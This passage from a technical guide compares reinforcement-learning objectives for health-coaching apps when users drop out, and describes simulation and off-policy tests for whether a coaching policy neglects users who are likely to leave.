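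If Y is activity in a single later week, such as week 26, a prompt in week 1 contributes nothing to it. Motivation-building raises Y for both users, so the coach chooses it for both. If half of the benefit lasts after departure, the likely leaver's expected activity in week 26 rises by 0.075 units. The coach also rejects pressure if people are clearly less active after leaving. For example, if leavers do 0.6 units of activity a week on their own, pressure lowers the likely stayer's expected activity in week 26 from 0.84 units to 0.64.

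Measuring Y only in week 26 of a 26-week programme also distorts the coach's choices, because activity in weeks 1 to 25 is not counted. A coach maximising total outcome would switch the likely stayer to prompts from week 19, when too little time remains to benefit from building motivation. A coach maximising Y would keep building motivation until week 25 and then send a prompt just in time for the measurement. Counting each person's activity over all 26 weeks, whether or not they are in the programme, removes this incentive. This is the total-outcome objective with a measured exit value.

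How the team handles missing measurements can change the objective without anyone noticing. If the team records a zero for everyone it can't reach, dropping out counts as complete failure. If it excludes those people, the average mostly reflects people who were likely to stay, and the coach's score rises when people with poor results drop out before week 26.

Long sequences of decisions make the estimates unstable, so Wolf and colleagues blend each candidate policy with the one the trial used. This also matters for slow-acting coaching, because the blend can give the candidate policy little weight early on. At decision t of T, the candidate's share is (t/T)^α. With α at 1 and 26 weekly decisions, that share is only 4% in week 1, when building would do the most good. Wolf and colleagues choose α from the data to balance stability against the distortion that blending causes, and prove that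 this distortion becomes negligible in large samples if α shrinks fast enough. It may not be negligible in a small trial, so a team running one should check the chosen α.

### Equal weight, minimum service and the worst-off group

Under the next three objectives, some people still stay longer than others, but the weight given to each person changes. The trade-offs below are again calculated from the running example.

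Per-user normalisation divides each person's total by the number of weeks they would be expected to stay under ordinary coaching:

Σᵢ E[total outcome of user i] / Lᵢ, with Lᵢ = 1/hᵢ

Normalisation divides each person's expected total outcome by its starting value, so the likely stayer (50/50) and the likely leaver (5/5) both start at 1. This rewards proportional improvement and can change who gets scarce help. A call that lowers this week's hazard by one percentage point is worth 0.5 units for the likely stayer and 0.05 for the likely leaver, but 0.01 for each after normalisation. With 20 such calls a week, giving them all to likely stayers adds 10 units of total outcome, and giving them all to likely leavers adds 1. The normalised objective rates these two plans equally, so using it could lose up to 9 units a week.

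Normalisation doesn't change which option the coach chooses for an individual user. Dividing both options' scores by 5 still leaves the prompt ahead of motivation-building for the user who is likely to leave. The divisor, Lᵢ, must also stay fixed during training. If the program divides by the number of weeks people actually stay, shortening their stay raises the score, which again favours pressuring them.

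A minimum-service rule keeps total outcome as the objective but guarantees everyone some amount of a particular kind of help:

maximise E[total outcome], subject to each user receiving at least m sessions

Guaranteeing one motivation-building session in week 1 reduces the gain by 0.40 units for each likely leaver, who would have gained more from a prompt, and by nothing for the likely stayer. Reserving 5 of the 20 weekly calls for likely leavers reduces the total gain from 10 units to 7.75, or by 0.45 units for each reserved call. A designer can show these losses to the people who run the programme and ask whether they would accept them.

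The guarantee should apply early, because a session promised for week 10 would reach 83% of likely stayers but 13% of likely leavers. It should also specify the kind of help, since the guaranteed messages could otherwise all be quick prompts.

A worst-group objective maximises the result of whichever group does worst:

max over policies of min(V₁, V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the average totals of the two groups. With totals of 50 and 5, the likely leavers are always the worst-off group, so they receive all 20 calls. That adds 1 unit a week instead of 10 and comes nowhere near closing the gap. Meanwhile, the objective is indifferent to how the likely stayers fare. Pressure would reduce their total from 50 to 11, but 11 is still more than 5, so the minimum doesn't change. The likely leavers would still get prompts, because a prompt gives them the higher measured total.

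Comparing gains works better than comparing totals. The designer can express each group's gain from calls as a share of what it would gain if it received all of them. Maximising the smaller share gives each group ten calls and adds 5.5 units a week, 4.5 fewer than the maximum.

Optimizing for the worst-off group can lower the average much more when everyone must receive the same treatment. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's recommender, it would mean always showing category B, because category A leaves half of the users with almost nothing. The average would fall by 58%, from 9.55 likes per user to 4.01.

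### Matching the objective to the purpose

The table shows what the coach does under each objective. For outcomes measured after departure, the assumption is that people who leave produce 0.6 units a week on their own and keep half the benefit of motivation-building.

| Objective | Likely stayer | Likely leaver | Pressure on likely stayer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total outcome, γ = 1 | Build | Prompt | Rejected | Withholds slow-acting help from likely leavers |
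| Survival-weighted, weights follow the policy | Build | Prompt | Rejected | Same as total outcome |
| Survival-weighted, frozen weights | Build | Prompt | Chosen | No credit for retention |
| Inverse-survival-weighted, 26 weeks | Build | Build | Chosen | No cost for driving people away |
| Average reward, nobody replaced | Tie | Tie | Tie | Zero for every policy |
| Outcome per occupied week, places refilled at once | Build | Prompt | Chosen | Gains from losing low-yield users |
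| Activity in week 26, everyone measured | Build | Build | Rejected | Ignores all earlier weeks |
| Total activity to week 26, everyone measured | Build | Build | Rejected | Requires data on people who left |
| Total divided by expected stay | Build | Prompt | Rejected | Changes only priorities between users |
| Total with one guaranteed building session | Build | Build | Rejected | Costs 0.40 units per likely leaver |
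| Total of the worst-off group | Tie | Prompt | Tie | Indifferent to everyone else |

For a coach meant to improve people's health, the best objective in the table is total activity up to a fixed date, measured for everyone who enrolled. Under this objective, the coach gives slow-acting help to people who are likely to leave if the benefit will last, and a departure counts as a loss only to the extent that people do worse without the coach. However, many programmes have no data on people who have left. They can use total outcome with a range of plausible exit values and write out the survival weights so that others can check them.

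Inverse-survival weighting suits a narrower question, such as which of two exercise plans works better for people who finish it. It is safe for training only if the available actions don't affect dropout. Otherwise, the team should reject any policy that scores well on this measure but lowers total outcome.

Maximizing outcome per occupied week suits a service with a fixed number of places and a waiting list. The calculation should include vacant weeks, and the service should forbid the coach from pushing out people who progress slowly. There is no reason to use this objective for an app that anyone can join.

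Normalisation and minimum service involve a different choice, which is how much total progress a programme should give up so that people who may leave soon also get a fair share of its help. The loss from each reserved call or session can be calculated, but the people responsible for the programme have to decide whether to accept it. Minimum service is easier to explain and check than normalisation, and only minimum service can guarantee motivation-building for people likely to leave when data on lasting benefits are missing.

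## Testing a coaching policy for neglect of likely leavers

A trained policy can behave differently from what its objective implies because of scarce data, a wrong flag at the end of an episode or a hazard model that omits the effect of coaching. A test on simulated users can detect these problems before the policy coaches real people. The test should measure lost benefit as well as differences in treatment, because different coaching can suit likely leavers.

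### Two groups that differ only in hazard

The tester creates two groups of simulated users with the same starting activity and the same response to every message, but with weekly dropout hazards of 2% and 20%. Real records can't provide this comparison, because people who leave early may also differ in age, health or response to coaching.

The tester does two control runs before the main test. In the first, both groups have the same hazard, so any difference in coaching comes from random variation in training or a programming error. In the second, the hazards differ, but the coach's actions affect only the current week's outcome. A coach that serves one user at a time should then treat both groups alike. If it doesn't, it probably had too little data on likely leavers. The tester can check this by simulating ten times as many likely leavers, which gives both groups about the same number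 of recorded weeks.

The main test adds the choice between a quick prompt and motivation-building. The tester trains a policy under each candidate objective, repeats the training with different random numbers, and records each group's actions, coaching time and outcomes. With one session in week 1 and no end date, a coach that correctly maximises total outcome should produce these results:

| | Likely stayer | Likely leaver |
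|---|---|---|
| Session in week 1 | Motivation-building | Prompt |
| Outcome per enrolled user | 57.35 | 6.00 |
| Outcome per active week | 1.15 | 1.20 |

Likely leavers seem slightly better served per active week, because the 1 unit from the prompt is a large part of their five-week total. Per enrolled user, they achieve about a tenth as much as likely stayers. Neither figure measures whether the coach chose well for likely leavers, so the tester should also run each group with the option the coach rejected.

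Total coaching time can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose the coach holds one session a week, giving likely stayers 20 minutes of motivation-building and likely leavers a one-minute prompt. If likely stayers remain for 50 weeks on average and likely leavers for five, they receive averages of 1,000 minutes and five minutes respectively. A factor of ten in that difference comes from how long each group stays, and the other factor of 20 comes from the coach's choices. Comparing minutes per active week isolates the effect of those choices.

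### Finding the hazard at which coaching changes

Two groups can reveal a difference in coaching but not where it begins. The tester therefore repeats the training at hazards from 1% to 30% and records where the coach stops building motivation. In the running example, the switch should occur at these hazards:

| Objective | Switches to prompts above |
|---|---|
| Total outcome, γ = 1 | 13.0% |
| Total outcome, γ = 0.99 | 12.2% |
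| Total outcome, γ = 0.95 | 8.5% |
| Total outcome, γ = 0.90 | 3.4% |
| Total outcome, dropout counted twice | 6.7% |
| Total activity to week 26, half the benefit lasts | Never |
| Inverse-survival-weighted, 26 weeks | Never |

Counting each user's dropout twice makes the policy switch at about half the correct dropout hazard, so the sweep can reveal the error even when the code looks right.

Policies will vary between training runs near the switch, because the two options are almost equally good there. At a hazard of 12%, motivation-building is worth only 0.10 units more than a prompt, while individual totals have a standard deviation of almost eight units. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.025 units takes about 227,000 simulated users for each option if their departures are independent, but only about 2,200 users if each one leaves in the same week under both options.

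### Changing only the predicted risk

The next step tests whether the coach reacts to the dropout prediction itself. The tester copies a simulated user and raises the predicted hazard from 2% to 20%, leaving activity, history and true hazard unchanged. If the action changes, the coach relies on the prediction. If it doesn't, but likely leavers and likely stayers still receive different coaching, the coach is probably responding to another sign of risk, such as recent app use or the number of weeks since enrolment.

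Because the true hazard stays the same, this step also measures the harm from a wrong prediction. In the running example, mistaking one likely stayer for a likely leaver cancels the gain from correctly identifying about 16 likely leavers.

If a policy has no separate input for predicted risk, the tester must instead change a feature such as app use, in a simulation where that feature affects only the dropout hazard. In real records, low app use might also mean that someone ignores long sessions, which could justify different coaching.

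### Letting the coach affect dropout

The tests so far hold each user's dropout hazard fixed, so they can't show whether the coach values retention correctly. The tester should repeat them with three actions from earlier examples. The coach should now prefer motivation-building that halves a likely leaver's later hazard. It should reject both pressure on likely stayers and the feature that rewards people for opening the app every day.

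Together, the tests can narrow down the cause of a problem.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Different coaching at equal hazards | Random variation in training or a programming error |
| Different coaching when actions have only immediate effects | Too little data on likely leavers |
| Switch to prompts near 13% | The implicit discount from dropout |
| Switch to prompts at a much lower hazard | An explicit discount, or dropout counted twice |
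| No switch at any hazard | An objective that ignores dropout, or benefits that outlast it |
| Prompts for likely leavers although building halves their hazard | A hazard model that omits past coaching |
| Pressure on likely stayers | No cost for departures, or a score per active week |
| Choice of the daily-opening feature | A retention bonus, intended or not |

The tester should change one setting at a time, because a result can have more than one cause. For example, a γ of 0.90 and an exit value that preserves half the benefit move the switch in opposite directions.

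### Averages that rise when people leave

Programme operators often watch the average outcome among active users. This average can improve even when nobody is doing any better. Suppose 1,000 people join, and coaching changes neither their outcomes nor their hazards. Half produce 1.2 units a week and have a hazard of 2%, and the other half produce 0.6 units and have a hazard of 20%.

| Week | Active users | Outcome per active user | Outcome per enrolled user |
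|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 666 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 462 | 1.13 | 0.52 |
| 26 | 304 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

By week 26 the average active user produces 33% more than in week 1, because almost everyone in the less active half has left. Over the same period, the outcome per enrolled user falls by 60%. The table counts people who have left as zero, but if the programme can measure their activity after they leave, it should use those measurements instead.

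Comparing coaches by the average outcome of their active users can also lead a team to choose a harmful coach. If another coach annoys the less active half and raises their hazard to 40%, the outcome per active user in week 5 is 1.13 instead of 1.02, but the outcome per enrolled user is 0.59 instead of 0.68.

Reporting the average together with the share of users still active makes the problem visible, since multiplying the two gives the outcome per enrolled user. The team should also track each month's new users separately, because a large intake can lower the average as misleadingly as departures raise it.

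### StepCountJITAI, a simulator in which messages drive people away

A team can start from an existing simulator, such as *StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024), which is free and simulates a walking app. JITAI stands for just-in-time adaptive intervention, a programme that fits its support to a person's changing circumstances. Each day the coach sends nothing, a generic message, or a message tailored to one of two contexts, such as being stressed or not stressed. A simulated programme lasts up to 50 days.

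Two quantities between 0 and 1 carry the effects of past messages. Habituation, H, measures how used the person has become to messages, and disengagement risk, D, measures how close the person is to leaving. With the default settings and no random variation, their values on the next day are

H′ = 0.9H after no message, or min(1, H + 0.05) after any message

D′ = D after no message, 0.9D after a generic or correctly tailored message, or min(1, D + 0.4) after a wrongly tailored one

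The reward is the day's additional steps. A correctly tailored message yields about 200(1 − H′), a generic one yields 50(1 − H′), and anything else yields almost nothing. The episode ends once D exceeds 0.99, with no further reward.

Someone who starts with a dropout risk of 0 leaves after three wrongly tailored messages in a row. Risk falls only after a good message, not during silence. At a risk of 0.8, the coach must send three good messages before it can safely make another mistake.

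Karine and Marlin added random variation and trained several coaches on 1,500 simulated programmes each. Three reinforcement-learning methods that plan ahead reached returns of about 3,000. Thompson sampling, which chose messages only for their immediate reward, reached about 1,500. These coaches knew the true context. In another test, where the coaches had to infer the context and were wrong about a quarter of the time, the planning methods' returns fell below 2,000.

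Much of the advantage of planning may come from managing habituation rather than preventing dropout. If habituation starts at zero and nothing varies at random, sending the right message every day yields about 1,900 steps, because the messages stop working after 20 days, while doing so every other day yields about 3,300. The reported returns alone don't show how much dropout contributed to the gap, so a tester should also record how many episodes end early.

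StepCountJITAI must be changed before it can test whether a coaching policy neglects likely leavers. Its simulated users leave only for reasons related to the messages, and without random variation a coach can keep them all by sending only generic messages. The simulator also has no action like motivation-building, whose benefits come later.

A tester could add a daily chance of leaving of 0.29% for likely stayers and 3.1% for likely leavers, which match their weekly hazards. About 87% of likely stayers and 21% of likely leavers would still be active on day 50. The tester would also need to add motivation-building and make the programme longer. In 50 days, building is worth less than a prompt even for the likely stayer, so a correct coach would send prompts to both groups and the test would find no difference. Building in week 1 becomes the better choice for the likely stayer only if the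 programme lasts at least nine weeks.

### A threshold that nobody can cross

A simulator can contain a dropout rule that never takes effect. *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) extends StepCountJITAI with people who are sometimes unable to walk and say so in a short text, such as "I twisted my ankle". Thompson sampling selects a candidate message, and a language model then blocks the message or lets it through based on the person's text. In one scenario, the median total reward was 920 with the language model and 623 without it.

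For these experiments, Karine and Marlin set the threshold for leaving above 1. The equation for the effect of messages caps risk at 1, so dropout cannot occur under that equation. The 2024 paper used a threshold of 1.5 deliberately, to make its demonstration runs last all 30 days.

One added rule leaves a small doubt about whether simulated users could leave. Being unable to walk raises risk by a further 10% of its current value, and the paper states no cap. Without one, a risk of 1 would become 1.1, which would cross a threshold of 1.05 but not one of 1.5. The paper doesn't give the exact threshold, but unless it was very close to 1, few or no simulated users could leave, and the higher reward reflects better-timed messages rather than better retention.

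*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) tested a similar method with dropout included, so a trial ended when dropout risk reached 1 and later rewards were zero. In one scenario, people had a 30% chance each day of becoming unable to walk and usually recovered by the next day. None of the Thompson-sampling trials lasted the full 50 days when a message sent while someone couldn't walk raised risk by 0.4, but all of them did when it raised risk by only 0.05. A neglect test could use these two settings to represent a group easily driven away by poor coaching and a group that tolerates it.

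The language model improved the reward even at 0.05, when nobody left. Blocking messages gave habituation time to fall, so the messages sent worked better. Karine and Marlin suggest that this may also explain why the most accurate of three language models got a lower reward than the other two, which wrongly blocked more messages and so gave people more rest. A higher total reward in this simulator is therefore weak evidence that a coach understands its users or keeps them longer.

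### The simulator for the ADAPT trial

Simulators fitted to data from real people can be more realistic, but they have the same gaps as that data. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* describes a simulator built for ADAPT, a nine-month trial of the HeartSteps app with cardiac rehabilitation patients. The coach decides twice a day, six days a week, whether to suggest an activity. Its goal is to improve a weekly score of how people feel about exercise.

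The team fitted the simulator to data from an earlier 12-week trial. They excluded 15 of the 43 people who completed it, eight because they had too little data and seven because their scores were already very high. They then tested each coach over 36 weeks on 75 simulated users drawn from models of the remaining 28 people, and repeated the test 200 times.

A coach with a weekly γ of 0.9 did better than one with a γ of 0.5, which gave almost no weight to outcomes more than two weeks away. But the standard coach with a γ of 0.9 did no better than sending suggestions at random. Only a version that also divided each week's reward among the 12 decisions that led to it did better, and the gain was small unless suggestions had a strong effect. The team chose that version for the trial. In the running example, a coach with a weekly γ of 0.9 would build motivation only in people with a hazard below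 3.4%, so the setting that works best for people who stay could still disadvantage likely leavers.

The ADAPT simulator can't show whether a coaching policy neglects likely leavers, because the variables it generates include missed surveys and days without the activity tracker, but not permanent departure. It also represents only people who completed 12 weeks. If equal numbers of likely stayers and likely leavers had started, about 90% of those still active in week 12 would be likely stayers. The team found that 90 to 98% of real measurements fell within the simulator's 95% ranges, but these measurements came from the same 28 people.

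To test for neglect, the team could add an exit state and estimate its hazards from data on everyone who enrolled. It would also need evidence on how people who left early had responded to suggestions.

### Language models as simulated users

A new programme may have no records from which to build a simulator. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could supply the missing data. For four earlier studies, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being, they asked five models to imagine a user in a given state who receives a given action. The models predicted the reward, such as how much effort the user would make, and the user's next state. They then trained policies on these predictions and tested the policies in simulations built from the real data.

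The policies beat the worst or random policies used for comparison, but only one combination of model and study matched the best policy learned from real data. People given the same prediction task did about as well as the best models, which suggests that predicting how someone else will respond to coaching is hard for anyone without data. Between 40 and 200 real samples per action gave more accurate estimates of rewards and next states than any model or the human raters. Generating more than about 200 artificial samples per action helped little. The largest of the five models had 70 billion parameters, so newer ones may do better.

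Albers and colleagues did not ask language models to predict dropout, which may require much more data than predicting rewards. Among likely stayers, a designer would expect about four departures in 200 user-weeks. The standard error of the estimated weekly hazard would be one percentage point, half the hazard itself. Language models could still help a team find programming errors or simulate unusual users, but the team should set the hazards itself and vary them as in the sweep.

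### Judging a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records collected under another policy. It can complement a simulation because it uses the responses of real people. Let μ(a|s) be the probability with which the old coach chose action a in state s, and π(a|s) the same probability for the new coach. For n enrolled users, a basic estimate of the new coach's total outcome per user is

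(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ ρᵢₜ Rᵢₜ

where Rᵢₜ is user i's outcome in week t, or zero after departure, and ρᵢₜ is the product of π(a|s)/μ(a|s) over that user's actions up to week t. The estimate gives more weight to users whose coaching resembled what the new coach would have done. It requires accurate records of the old probabilities, and the old coach must have had some chance of taking every action the new one would take.

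Users who left must stay in the average, with their zeros, because departures are part of each coach's effect. This estimate therefore does not divide by the probability of staying, unlike inverse-survival weighting.

The evidence runs out first for likely leavers. Suppose the old coach chose between a prompt and motivation-building at random each week, with equal probability, and the new coach would always choose motivation-building. By week 5, only one user in 32 has a history that matches the new coach's choices. If 1,000 people of each type had started, about 29 likely stayers and 13 likely leavers would have matching histories and still be active. By week 10, the expected number is below one for each type.

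Estimating only the effect of motivation-building in week 1, followed by the old coach, takes far less data. The tester compares the half of each group that received motivation-building in week 1 with the other half. In week 5, about 205 likely leavers from each half would still be active. Comparing the two halves' outcomes, with zeros for everyone who had left, directly tests whether early motivation-building helps likely leavers.

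### When dropout depends on what nobody recorded

Records can be misleading even when the old coach acted at random, because the last week before departure often has no recorded outcome. Suppose 50 people have a good week, worth 1.5 units, and 50 have a bad week, worth 0.5. Everyone who has a good week records it, but 40% of those who have a bad week delete the app before recording it. The 80 recorded weeks average 1.125 units, while the true average for all 100 people is 1.

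Inverse-probability weighting can correct the average if the app has data identifying the bad weeks, such as a rating from a midweek check-in. The tester estimates that 60% of people with a bad rating record their week, and divides each of their outcomes by 0.6. The 30 recorded bad weeks then count as 50, and the average returns to 1. If the app has no such data, the tester knows only that 80% of people recorded their week. Dividing every outcome by 0.8 gives all records the same extra weight and leaves the average at 1.125.

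Statisticians call dropout ignorable when the recorded information explains who leaves, and nonignorable when it also depends on something unrecorded, such as the bad week itself. The ADAPT simulator similarly assumes that, among people who find the app equally useful, those who skip a survey feel the same about exercise as those who answer it. If people skip surveys because exercise has become unpleasant, the simulator's estimates will be too optimistic.

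Doubly robust methods, such as the one in the 2026 paper on survival under time-varying treatments, combine the weights with a model of the outcome. With enough data, their estimates can be accurate if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. Neither will be correct if someone leaves because of a bad week that wasn't recorded.

Wang and colleagues' 2025 method can handle that case, but only with an extra variable that has no direct effect on dropout. For a walking app, the weather might qualify if it affects how far people walk but gives them no other reason to delete the app, though that assumption can't be confirmed from the records.

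A tester without a suitable variable can calculate a range for each user's total. If each user's last week is unrecorded and was worth between 0 and 1 unit, the likely leaver's total lies between 4 and 5 units and the likely stayer's between 49 and 50. The missing week leaves up to 20% of the likely leaver's total uncertain, but only 2% of the likely stayer's.

### Outcomes that never exist

Some outcomes are missing because they never happened. Someone who deletes a walking app in week 3 still takes steps in week 10, which a tracker could have recorded, but has no response to the app's week-10 message because the app never sent them one. Medical statisticians call this truncation by death, after studies in which patients die before researchers can measure their quality of life. Weighting the remaining users to represent those who left would assign the leavers responses they could not have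 had.

Comparing only the users who remain doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a programme tests ordinary coaching against a more demanding style and counts the exercise plans users complete in the app in week 10. Of every 100 people, 50 would stay under either style and complete an average of 1.2 plans each. Another 30 would stay only under ordinary coaching and complete an average of 0.6, and the other 20 would leave under either style.

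| Plans completed in week 10 | Ordinary coaching | Demanding coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Per active user | 0.98 | 1.20 |
| Per enrolled user | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Per user who would stay under either | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The demanding style appears 23% better among active users, although it helps nobody complete more plans. The users who would stay under either style correspond to the always-survivors in the 2025 paper on truncation by death. A comparison restricted to these users correctly shows that the style has no effect on them, but it omits the 30 people the style drove away, who are included only in the figure per enrolled user.

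The always-survivors are also hard to identify, because each person is coached in only one style. If everyone who would stay under the demanding style would also stay under ordinary coaching, the always-survivors' share of users can be calculated from the retention rates as 50%, but there is still no way to tell which of the 80 people active under ordinary coaching belong to that group. Outcome per enrolled user can be measured without identifying them. If the programme assigns people to the two styles at random, it can compare everyone who started, counting zero completed plans for those who left.
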